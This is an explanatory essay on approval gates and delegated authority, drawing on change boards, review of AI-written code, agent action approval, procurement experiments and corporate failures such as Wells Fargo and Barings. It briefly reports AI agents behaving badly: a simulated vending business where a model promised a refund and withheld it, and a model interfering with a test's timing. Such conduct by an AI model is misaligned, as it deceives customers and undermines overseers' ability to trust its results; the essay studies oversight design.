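An approval rate of about 90 per cent does not show how well a board catches bad changes. Suppose a board rejects 85 of 1,000 proposed changes, and 3.8 per cent of the 915 it approves, or about 35, cause incidents. If all 85 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board caught 85 of 120 bad changes, or 71 per cent. If it had picked the 85 at random, it would have caught only about three of 38. The approval rate and the later incident rate are the same in both cases, and neither includes mistakes that teams corrected before submitting. A board that rejects nothing all year may still have improved some proposals or kept two risky changes from happening on the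 same night.

The FCA's other findings give mixed support for reducing control. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that made smaller and more frequent releases. Firms that did more of their work by DevOps methods, which join development and operations staff and often involve frequent automated releases, had slightly more failures. The FCA thought the sample too small for a firm conclusion about DevOps. Emergency changes go through some checks faster, and only 1.5 per cent of them caused a new incident. This may be only weak evidence that the full process adds little, because staff may not log a new incident when they already have one open for the same problem.

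A firm could measure what its board catches by letting randomly chosen changes skip it and comparing the results, much as an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gave randomly chosen purchasing officers more freedom. Neither the FCA's review nor the surveys did this.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

AI can make requests arrive much faster without giving an organisation any more reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main codebase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

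By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. He and colleagues estimate that AI caused between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

At first the queue slowed down, as the formula predicts. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written comment from a human reviewer took more than about 114 hours from first commit to merging, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company then kept up by sending fewer changes through careful human review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer from 39 to 21. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19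 to 84 per cent.

The share of changes that developers later undid, or reverted, did not rise. One explanation is that human reviewers had been catching few serious faults. Another is that the AI tools caught about as many. The extra faults may also still be in the code. As He and colleagues point out, reverts miss many defects and don't measure whether code has become harder to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people now read the code. The result shows that less human review need not lead to a sudden rise in reverts, but it comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, so it doesn't show that other firms can safely reduce review.

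Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest. Longer code may explain some of this fall, but reviewers' workload may also have affected how they reviewed code that people wrote themselves. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-authored ones became common.

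An organisation can therefore keep its approval rule while its reviews get weaker. The queue formula leaves out this decline because it assumes that reviewers do the same work on every request, however long the queue is.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Some gates apply to each action an agent takes. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user to approve each action. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. As with change boards, a high approval rate doesn't in itself show that people were careless, since most of the actions may have been harmless. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may well stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue.

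Willison, an independent software developer, thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour. He prefers Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software decides which actions can go ahead, but he points out that it doesn't prevent every unwanted action.

Many users give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

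Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but in 32 per cent of interruptions people were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users caught more dangerous actions.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents its customers had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks but 67 per cent for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and could see only part of each customer's system.

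If about 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a person who has to approve every action sees about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would remove more than 99 per cent of the prompts. But the deployer would have to specify those actions in advance, and might miss a series of small steps that nobody can undo once they are complete.

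### Letting automated checks decide

An organisation can also release a change to its live systems as soon as the change passes automated tests, without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that support for this fell in surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed it for some changes or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent, with 32 per cent already allowing it and 24 per cent still building towards it. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

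The two samples are only partly comparable. They were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the surveys did not follow the same organisations over time. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53 per cent of the August sample and 44 per cent of the July one. This difference doesn't explain the fall, because support among those people dropped even further, from 88 to 61 per cent.

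Sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of it either. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), and about 118 of the 140 people in the August survey worked for organisations that deploy agents. A 19-point gap would rarely arise by chance in random samples of about that size, but these samples weren't random. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 157 enterprises that put the figure at about two-thirds. If that survey counted organisations in the same way, July's figure may have been unusually high. The surveyed organisations seem to have become more cautious, but the size of the change across all companies is uncertain.

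They had some reason for caution. In an August survey, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Plumb gives no such figure for changes that a person had also approved, so the survey doesn't show whether human approval would have prevented those failures.

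### When approval is worth the wait

The average benefit of reviewing a request is

share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests the reviewer catches × loss prevented by each catch.

The organisation has to compare this with the cost of the delay and of the reviewer's time. In the refund example, the group lost about £49,000 if staff noticed the error after two days and fixed it within an hour. If 4 per cent of proposed changes contain an error like that, the reviewer catches half of these errors, and urgent fixes skip the queue, each review saves £980 on average. Assume also that each day's delay to a proposed change costs £500. When the office receives 40 requests a week, the delay costs £350 per request, so review is worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs less than the remaining £630. At 48 requests a week, the delay costs £1,750 per request, which is more than review saves,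 so the office does more harm than good even though its reviewers are just as skilled.

The loss is £49,000 only if the bad wording reaches all 40 customer-service agents. If only one team uses it, the loss is about £1,225 and a review saves less than £25. Headquarters would therefore do better to review a template that all the teams share and let each team decide its own wording.

The case for prior approval is also stronger for irreversible actions, such as binding orders. An organisation gains less from prior approval when it can try a change on a few agents first and roll it back quickly. Prior approval also works better when requests are rare, because the queue stays short and a reviewer who sees three a week has time to read them properly.

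The reviewer also needs to know something the requester doesn't, or she will catch little that a colleague on the team couldn't have caught sooner. DORA recommends that colleagues review individual changes while the board concentrates on coordination between teams and on major business decisions. It also warns that people far from a change may not understand its consequences. At the retail group, headquarters may know that two teams have promised customers the same stock, or that the group is about to drop a supplier. It can then stop an order that looks sensible to the team placing it. But it has no such advantage in judging whether a refund message will make sense to one shop's customers.

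## What happened when organisations moved authority to the front line

The government of Punjab, Pakistan, is one of the few organisations to have tested an approval requirement by relaxing it for some staff and keeping it for others. Each public office in the province has a procurement officer who buys supplies such as paper and cleaning products. For most purchases, the officer collects three quotes, chooses the cheapest, takes delivery and sends the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency. The supplier gets no money until that branch approves the purchase. Its staff can delay payment by asking for more documents, and this is their main source of power over procurement officers.

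### Purchasing officers in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups, and 587 took part. One group kept the existing procedure, another got more autonomy, a third got performance pay and the last got both.

Officers in the autonomy group each received 100,000 rupees in cash, about $1,000 or a tenth of an average budget, to spend without prior approval. Their other purchases still needed approval, but the finance department sent out a checklist of the documents that the Accountant General could lawfully demand. The officers' autonomy was bounded, since they still had to document their cash purchases and auditors could still examine those purchases after the financial year ended.

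Offices in all four groups also had to record their purchases in an online system, and the researchers visited some offices at random to check the goods. The experiment therefore shows how officers used more freedom when their purchases were recorded, and they might have behaved differently without records.

Autonomy reduced the prices officers paid by about 9 per cent. Bandiera and colleagues compared prices for the same variety of each good across some 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods. They found no sign that officers bought worse goods or different quantities. Performance bonuses of between half a month's and two months' salary reduced prices by only 3 per cent, and the true effect could have been zero.

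These effects differed greatly between districts. Budgets lapse at the end of June, so Bandiera and colleagues treated a high share of approvals in June as a sign that the local monitors were holding up purchases. Where this share was below 22 per cent, autonomy made no difference to prices. In the other districts, it reduced them by about 13 per cent. Performance pay showed the opposite pattern. It reduced prices by 6 per cent where monitors approved purchases promptly, but had no effect where more than 48 per cent of approvals came in June, probably because officers there had little control over what they paid. Bandiera and colleagues did not plan this comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But autonomy also cut the longest delays only in districts with slow monitors, which is consistent with their explanation.

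Their explanation is that monitors can be lazy or corrupt too, which they illustrate with invented prices. A good officer working alone pays 100 for an item, and a bad one pays 123. A good monitor brings the bad officer's price down to 113. With a bad monitor, the good officer pays 135 and the bad one 138. On these figures, if half the officers are bad, requiring a monitor's prior approval lowers the average price only when fewer than one in six monitors is bad.

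Faster payment explains only part of the saving. Even if the cash had spared suppliers a six-month wait, they would have had to charge 242 per cent annual interest for faster payment to explain the whole price cut. Officers with autonomy also spent 16 per cent more time on procurement. Bandiera and colleagues roughly estimate that this extra time explains 62 per cent of the fall in prices in districts with slow monitors. Officers also became less interested in suppliers who could give them credit or help them get approvals.

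Governments may keep strict rules because they fear a few scandalous purchases more than many slightly overpriced ones. The experiment gave no sign that autonomy made extremely high prices more common. However, officers had this autonomy for only a year, and the cash sums were small. Bandiera and colleagues point out that a permanent change might attract officers who want to exploit it.

### State-owned firms in India

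Before 1997, the boards of India's state-owned firms needed approval from a committee of ministry officials for major investments. A programme that began that year gave boards much larger powers by letting profitable firms apply to make some of these decisions themselves and only notify the government. The decisions covered capital spending, joint ventures, and staff training and retirement schemes. Kala (2024), in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, followed 165 of these firms from 1992 to 2009.

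The programme had three levels, with the spending limits that Kala's *Supplement to "The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes"* (2024) sets out.

| Level | What the firm had to show | Limit per project, 1997–2005 | Limit per project, 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Ratna II | Three consecutive years of profit, positive net worth and no need for government budget support | 1.5 billion rupees or half of net worth, whichever was lower | 2.5 billion rupees or half of net worth, whichever was lower |
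| Mini-Ratna I | The same, plus a pre-tax profit of at least 300 million rupees in one of those years | 3 billion rupees or all of net worth, whichever was lower | 5 billion rupees or all of net worth, whichever was lower |
| Navratna | Stricter conditions, which changed over time | None | None |

The limits applied to each project, so a firm could spend several times as much in a year by running several projects.

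The government may have given autonomy to the firms it expected to do best, which would make a simple comparison of firms with and without autonomy misleading. Kala therefore compared firms that had met the basic profit and net-worth conditions before 1997 with firms that had not, whether or not they later received autonomy. Of the 89 firms that had met the conditions, 67 later received autonomy.

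After the programme began, value added (sales minus the cost of materials, power and fuel) rose by 5.4 billion rupees more in the eligible firms than in the others. Value added averaged 9.6 billion rupees across the sample. Eligible firms also increased their capital by about 11 billion rupees more, and spent more on wages. But Kala found no clear change in productivity, meaning how much a firm produces with a given amount of capital and labour.

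Managers also moved away from some of the government's aims. Markups, which measure how far prices exceed costs, rose by about half their average level. The chance that a firm was building employee housing in a given year fell by 14.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.2 per cent. The share of temporary workers did not clearly change.

The programme is therefore evidence both that bounded autonomy can work and that it can let managers drift from the owner's aims. Nothing in Kala's results suggests that managers broke the rules. The limits restricted how much they could spend on a project but did not require them to build housing or keep prices low. Similarly, a £5,000 order limit would not stop the retailer's purchasing agents from buying only the best-selling products, even if headquarters wanted every shop to carry a full range.

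The programme had most effect where managers and the government seem to have disagreed, which helps explain the drift. Some firms had paid the government a dividend in every profitable year before 1997, which Kala takes as a sign of conflict because their managers would probably have preferred to reinvest the money. Among these firms, those eligible for the programme increased their capital by 15.4 billion rupees more than ineligible ones. Among the other firms, the difference was 5.6 billion and statistically uncertain. Delegation changes little if managers already want what the owner wants, so the largest changes are likely where the two disagree.

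The spending limits may also have determined which firms benefited. Eligible firms with above-median room to invest under the limits gained 6.4 billion rupees in value added, while those with less room had no detectable gain. This suggests a very tight limit can remove the benefit of autonomy along with the risk. But the limits depended partly on net worth, so firms with little room may have been too small to gain much.

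The government enforced its safeguards loosely. Firms were supposed to appoint at least three independent directors before using their new powers, but in 2003 only 11 per cent of state-owned firms with data on their boards reported having even one. Firms also kept their autonomy even if they stopped making profits, and Kala records only one case in which the government withdrew a firm's autonomy. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the government could have quickly corrected a firm's course.

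Kala could not test how the same powers would have affected loss-making firms, or separate the effect of each power. The comparison was also not randomised. But eligible firms that never received autonomy did no better than ineligible firms, which makes it less likely that eligible firms would have grown faster anyway.

### Hungarian contracts below the auction threshold

Hungary also relaxed control over smaller purchases, with worse results. Its public bodies had awarded most contracts by open auction, but a law passed in 2011 let them avoid an auction if they expected a contract to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). They could instead invite at least three firms and choose among them. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017), a draft paper, examined about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014.

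Each buyer estimated the contract's value before choosing a procedure. After the reform, many more estimates fell just below 25 million forints and fewer fell just above. Buyers seem to have avoided auctions by reducing the size of some purchases rather than by splitting large contracts into small ones, since the pattern looked much the same when Szucs combined each buyer's contracts with the same supplier in the same year. The clustering below 25 million forints was stronger among contracts with at least one bidder connected to the governing party.

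At the threshold, contracts awarded by invitation cost 9 per cent more than other contracts relative to the buyer's estimate, and went to firms that were about 32 per cent less productive. But buyers who made an effort to avoid auctions may have been less competent or more corrupt to begin with. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to estimate how much of the difference this explained, and concluded that discretion itself raised prices by 8 per cent and lowered the productivity of the winning firms by 12 per cent. A second model, which relied on more assumptions, gave 6 and 10 per cent.

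The price result may be less reliable than the productivity result. A buyer who deliberately underestimated a contract's value to get below the threshold would appear to have overpaid, even if the price was fair. Productivity is less open to this problem because Szucs calculated it from the firms' accounts for 2006 to 2009. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds that discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive firms and benefited firms with political connections.

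In the simulations in Szucs's draft, the best policy required auctions only above a threshold of about 6 million forints. A low threshold even raised average productivity slightly, because buyers who wanted to favour a firm had to shrink the contract to stay below it.

The reforms in Punjab and Hungary both gave buyers more freedom, but they removed different kinds of control. Punjab limited the power of officials who could delay a payment and possibly profit from doing so. Hungary let buyers keep out competitors they had not invited, which helps a buyer who wants to favour a particular supplier. The Punjab officers also spent small sums on standard goods, so an auditor could easily compare their prices. These differences probably matter more than whether a control is central or local. An organisation considering whether to drop a control should ask who profits from it now and who could profit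 if it were removed.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Managers can also use discretion badly because they misjudge people, even when they aren't trying to favour anyone. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test that graded applicants green (the best), yellow or red. Managers were encouraged to use the grades but could hire whomever they preferred.

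The typical worker in these jobs left after 99 days, so keeping people longer was valuable to the firms. After a workplace introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer, which suggests that the grades contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often managers went against the grades, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed about 6 per cent less time, even after adjusting for differences between workplaces and applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

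Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same workplace a month or more later, so they could be compared more directly with the applicants chosen first. When managers had first chosen a red applicant over yellow and green ones, the yellow and green applicants stayed about 12 and 14 per cent longer, respectively, than the red one. When managers had chosen a yellow applicant over a green one, the green applicant stayed only about 4 per cent longer, and this estimate is uncertain. Managers might have been accepting shorter service in exchange for higher productivity, but Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence of this in data on hourly output, which covered about a quarter of the hires.

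The study doesn't show that firms should forbid exceptions. It did not assign discretion at random, and its data include hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because better-graded applicants turned the job down. The recruiters also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In more complex jobs, a manager may notice things that a test misses.

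The method is useful whatever one thinks of the result. An organisation that records each recommendation, each exception and what happened afterwards can estimate which managers' exceptions improve outcomes. It could then give those managers more freedom and the others less.

### When conditions change quickly

The "localist" view, which follows Hayek, is that decisions should be made locally when conditions are changing. The "centralist" view is that a crisis calls for painful choices, such as closing a site, which local managers may put off. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared the two views using data on firms in ten OECD countries and on workplaces in the United States.

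Aghion and colleagues found that in the sectors the 2008–09 recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more before the crisis did better than more centralised firms. In a working version of their paper, they estimated that these differences in organisation explained about 15 per cent of the variation between countries in growth after the crisis. Firms chose how much to delegate, so the decentralised ones may have done better because of other strengths. Aghion and colleagues expect decentralisation to be the worse choice in many environments, although it seems to have helped the average firm in bad times.

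Many armies have adopted an approach called mission command so that they can act quickly when a plan no longer fits the situation. The commander states what the operation should achieve, why it matters and what subordinates must not do, and leaves the method to them. Suppose an officer has orders to hold a bridge so that a retreating unit can cross. If the unit crosses somewhere else, the officer can see that the bridge no longer matters. Without knowing the purpose of the order, the officer might keep defending it.

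Mission command descends from a Prussian and German approach called *Auftragstaktik*. Small Wars Journal describes it as a response to communications too poor for close control, and credits the Prussian army with a culture of "bounded initiative" in which a mistake was considered better than hesitation. In the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force delegated even though its communications were good. Armies may therefore delegate either because headquarters can't direct subordinates or because subordinates are well enough informed to act without direction.

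Historians disagree about how far German commanders practised this approach. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the term for it appeared in military publications only in the 1890s, and some writers deny that it ever existed officially. Gross, in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army*, finds that it did not work quite as its admirers imagine. War on the Rocks reports that the historian Robert Citino considers much of what people say about it a myth, and cites a veteran who fought the Germans and was more impressed by how constantly they communicated during combat.

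An article in Task & Purpose argues that German command in the First World War was normally centralised and that genuine mission command lasted only a few months. The German army still thought of itself as practising mission command, so subordinates were unsure how much authority they had. Whether the US Army practises mission command today is also disputed. NDU Press (2020) reports that most professionals think it is the right approach, but some critics say the army does not live up to it.

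This history can't show how much mission command contributed to victory or defeat, because armies also differed in training, equipment and much else. But if senior officers keep overruling decisions they have officially delegated, subordinates may start asking permission again, which brings back the delays of central control.

### What carries over to AI agents

All of this evidence concerns people, and part of the gain in Punjab came because officers who got more authority spent more time looking for good prices. An AI purchasing agent won't work harder because someone trusts it, although its deployer could pay for it to compare more suppliers. If headquarters stops approving the agent's orders, it should expect to avoid the approval delay, but it has no reason to expect a 9 per cent fall in prices.

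Agents also have no careers to protect and no use for bribes. Procurement officers in Punjab were much more likely to say that incomplete paperwork would seriously harm their careers than to say that overpaying would. The employees who write an agent's instructions have careers too, so if auditors punish missing documents more than high prices, a team may instruct its agent to choose suppliers with perfect paperwork. Where people still approve an agent's orders, they can be as slow or self-interested as the monitors in Punjab.

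Agents could also repeat the drift seen in India without any selfish motive. Managers there built less employee housing even though they knew the government valued it, whereas an agent might neglect an aim because nobody mentioned it. A good officer under mission command can often fill such gaps from training and experience shared with the commander, but a deployer has to test whether an agent fills them in the same way. The deployer should also check whether agents shape their orders to fit a limit, as Hungarian buyers did. An agent told to get stock quickly may find that a £4,900 order avoids the wait that a £5,100 order would face.

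Using copies of one agent changes the risk of delegation more than any of this. Suppose each of 40 human buyers has an independent 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding a new rule. On average two will get it wrong, and there is about a one in 50,000 chance that ten or more will. If the retailer instead uses 40 copies of one purchasing agent with the same instructions, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this design misreads the rule, the average is still two, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 40 get it wrong together. The studies of human staff average over hundreds of people with different habits, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

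Copying also has the advantage of making delegation easier to test. In Punjab, Bandiera and colleagues needed hundreds of offices partly because officers differed so much. A retailer could let a random half of its identical purchasing agents order without approval and compare their prices with those of the rest, although differences between the shops would remain. If one arrangement worked better, headquarters could apply it to every agent at once, preferably after trying it on a few more.

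An agent's speed makes some safeguards designed for people much weaker. The officers in Punjab recorded an average of about 18 purchases of the studied goods a year, so a year-end audit could find a problem before it had affected many purchases. An agent could place 18 orders within minutes, which at £5,000 each would total £90,000. Limits on single projects worked tolerably in India partly because a firm can build only so many factories at a time. An agent that can repeat a transaction quickly also needs a limit on its total spending and checks that run while it works.

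Checks can be faster because a deployer can log everything an agent does through the deployer's own systems. Hoffman and colleagues could not see which applicants had received job offers, but a log could include every offer an agent made and every recommendation that a person overrode. The deployer could then study exceptions more reliably than Hoffman and colleagues did. It would still have no record of what happened inside a supplier's system, and the reason an agent gave for an order might not be the real one.

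A complete log is also of little use if nobody examines it. The Hungarian contracts were in public records, and anyone who plotted their values could see the cluster just below 25 million forints. To explain the cluster, Szucs had to link the contracts to company accounts and to a list of politically connected firms.

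## How delegated control has failed in organisations

Branch employees at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The personnel department held plenty of information about the people the bank dismissed for this, but nobody there analysed the cases together. Such an analysis would have exposed the problem. Investigators later traced how control had failed at Wells Fargo, as others did for Barings Bank, the Boeing 737 MAX and a US military operation over Iraq.

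### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, the head of each business decided how to run it and controlled its risk and personnel staff. Managers had a saying for this, "run it like you own it". The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how this worked in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The division's risk officers answered mainly to Carrie Tolstedt, who led it from 2007. The chief risk officer at headquarters could do little more than try to persuade her.

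Tolstedt and her head of planning were responsible for the sales goals, which managers passed down to regions and branches. The division's leaders often expected only half the regions to meet their goals. Frequent reports ranked managers against one another, and sales affected pay, promotion and performance reviews. Some employees opened accounts without the customer's consent. Some also moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as if the customer was using it, a practice known as simulated funding. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that employees may have opened and funded in this way.

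The bank did set limits. It could dismiss employees for opening an account without consent, and the division tracked the share of new accounts that customers had put money into. From 2010, district managers risked losing some of their incentive pay if this share was too low. But simulated funding made the share look higher. Like the Hungarian buyers, managers also adjusted their behaviour to the threshold. The head of the Arizona region told one manager to keep branches above the minimum of 87.5 per cent and warned that aiming for 100 would lose sales.

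Senior regional managers objected to the goals, partly because each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including the unwanted accounts. For example, a branch might open 100 accounts, 20 of them unwanted, and be given a goal of 110 for the next year. If there were still only 80 willing customers, this 10 per cent increase would require staff to open 50 per cent more unwanted accounts, 30 instead of 20. Tolstedt's team generally treated such objections as bargaining for lower goals.

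Other warnings reached the chief executive and the board, but in a weaker form. In 2013, the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank had dismissed about 1 per cent of the division's staff for breaking sales rules. He took this as a sign that nearly everyone else was behaving well, although the figure included only those the bank had caught. In May 2015, the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the division. Managers gave a figure of about 230, although the total for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors did not learn that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011 until it settled with regulators in September 2016.

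The directors blamed both the sales goals and the bank's decentralised structure. The goals created the pressure to cheat. They came from the top of the division, and some of the strongest objections came from managers closer to the branches, so a branch employee would hardly have thought of the bank as decentralised. But the division's independence from headquarters helps to explain why the pressure lasted so long, because the risk officers who might have challenged the goals worked for the person who set them.

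The bank later abolished product sales goals. It also moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The share of new accounts with money in them had already begun to recover in 2013, when the goals started to grow more slowly. This suggests that the goals mattered, but the bank was also scrutinising sales more closely by then, and we can't separate the two effects from these figures.

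The directors were also judging a structure they had overseen. Bloxham (2017) argues in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal. They did admit that they should have centralised risk control earlier, demanded more detailed plans from managers and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt.

AI agents would have the same fault if they could meet a target by harming the deployer's wider interests. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business and was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and did not pay it. If the retail group's headquarters gave all 40 customer-service agents a target for reducing refunds, the agents in every shop could start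 behaving this way at once.

### One trader in charge of the accounts at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading losses at its Singapore office. Nick Leeson, who ran trading there, had only limited authority to take risks. His main business was supposed to be arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling a matching one on another to profit from a small price difference. The two positions offset each other, so large losses should have been unlikely. In fact Leeson was betting on market movements, and The Independent reported that his office had also been selling options without authority since 1992.

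Leeson could hide the losses because he also supervised the back office, where staff settled the trades and kept the accounts. Under separation of duties, the person who carries out a transaction must not also record or check it. Barings ignored this rule in Singapore. A settlement manager who did not answer to Leeson could have reported the losses to London.

London still received several warnings. In August 1994, an internal audit recommended that Leeson stop supervising the accounts immediately, but his superiors did not make him stop. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange complained about a $100 million shortfall in margin, the deposit that an exchange requires against possible losses. According to The Independent, the exchange could not get an adequate explanation from Barings because Leeson was away. However, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that an auditor had found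 the office's controls satisfactory despite the lack of separation of duties (Hansard, 1995).

Leeson's requests for money should have been the hardest warning to miss. He needed cash to cover his losses, and headquarters in London sent him £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital. He could not have continued without these transfers, so Barings had a form of central approval, but headquarters kept paying without finding out why a supposedly low-risk business needed so much.

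Barings lost £927 million, against capital of about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Investigators, in a report quoted by The Independent, thought that until February 1995 Barings could probably still have avoided collapse, because only a quarter of the losses had occurred by the end of January. The bank's capital could have covered that quarter, about £232 million. Other evidence suggested that Barings was technically bankrupt by the end of 1994, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' estimate. If the estimate is right, three-quarters of the loss came in the last few weeks, long after the internal auditors' warning.

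Barings had no chance to reform itself, because administrators took over its parent company on 26 February 1995 and the Dutch bank ING then bought the business for £1. The British government published the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) that July. In 1998, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, included separation of duties in its principles for banks' internal controls.

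The retailer would repeat Barings' mistake if a purchasing agent placed orders and also kept the only record of them. A second agent running the same model might not be an independent check, because both could misread an invoice in the same way. An agent could also alter its own test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with a test's timing when asked to make a program faster. Statements from the retailer's bank and suppliers would be a better check on the orders, provided the agent cannot edit them.

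### Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

US aviation law deliberately allows some of the overlap that Barings allowed through neglect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, can let a manufacturer's employees certify parts of its aircraft. It delegates this work because it has too few staff to check everything and because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The second reason is close to Hayek's argument for local decisions. These employees act as the FAA's authorised representatives while remaining on the company's payroll.

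The FAA used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA was supposed to keep safety-critical or novel features for itself. But Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* that the agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

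How much Boeing could certify depended on what it told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

Important test results also stayed inside the company. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

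The FAA did not require representatives to pass on every safety concern, so this silence did not always break a rule. They may also have been afraid to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Other information reached the FAA but not the officials who needed it. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change that summer, but the officials who agreed to the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

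Even so, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, but also concluded that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. World of Aviation quotes the inspector general's finding that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

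Correction was slow even after the first crash. The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, more than two months later. Its managers were still reviewing the resulting report when the second aircraft crashed in March. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after that crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

Congress strengthened the FAA's oversight powers in December 2020. The new law also allowed larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but his office still lists two as open, including one to update the FAA's rules on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

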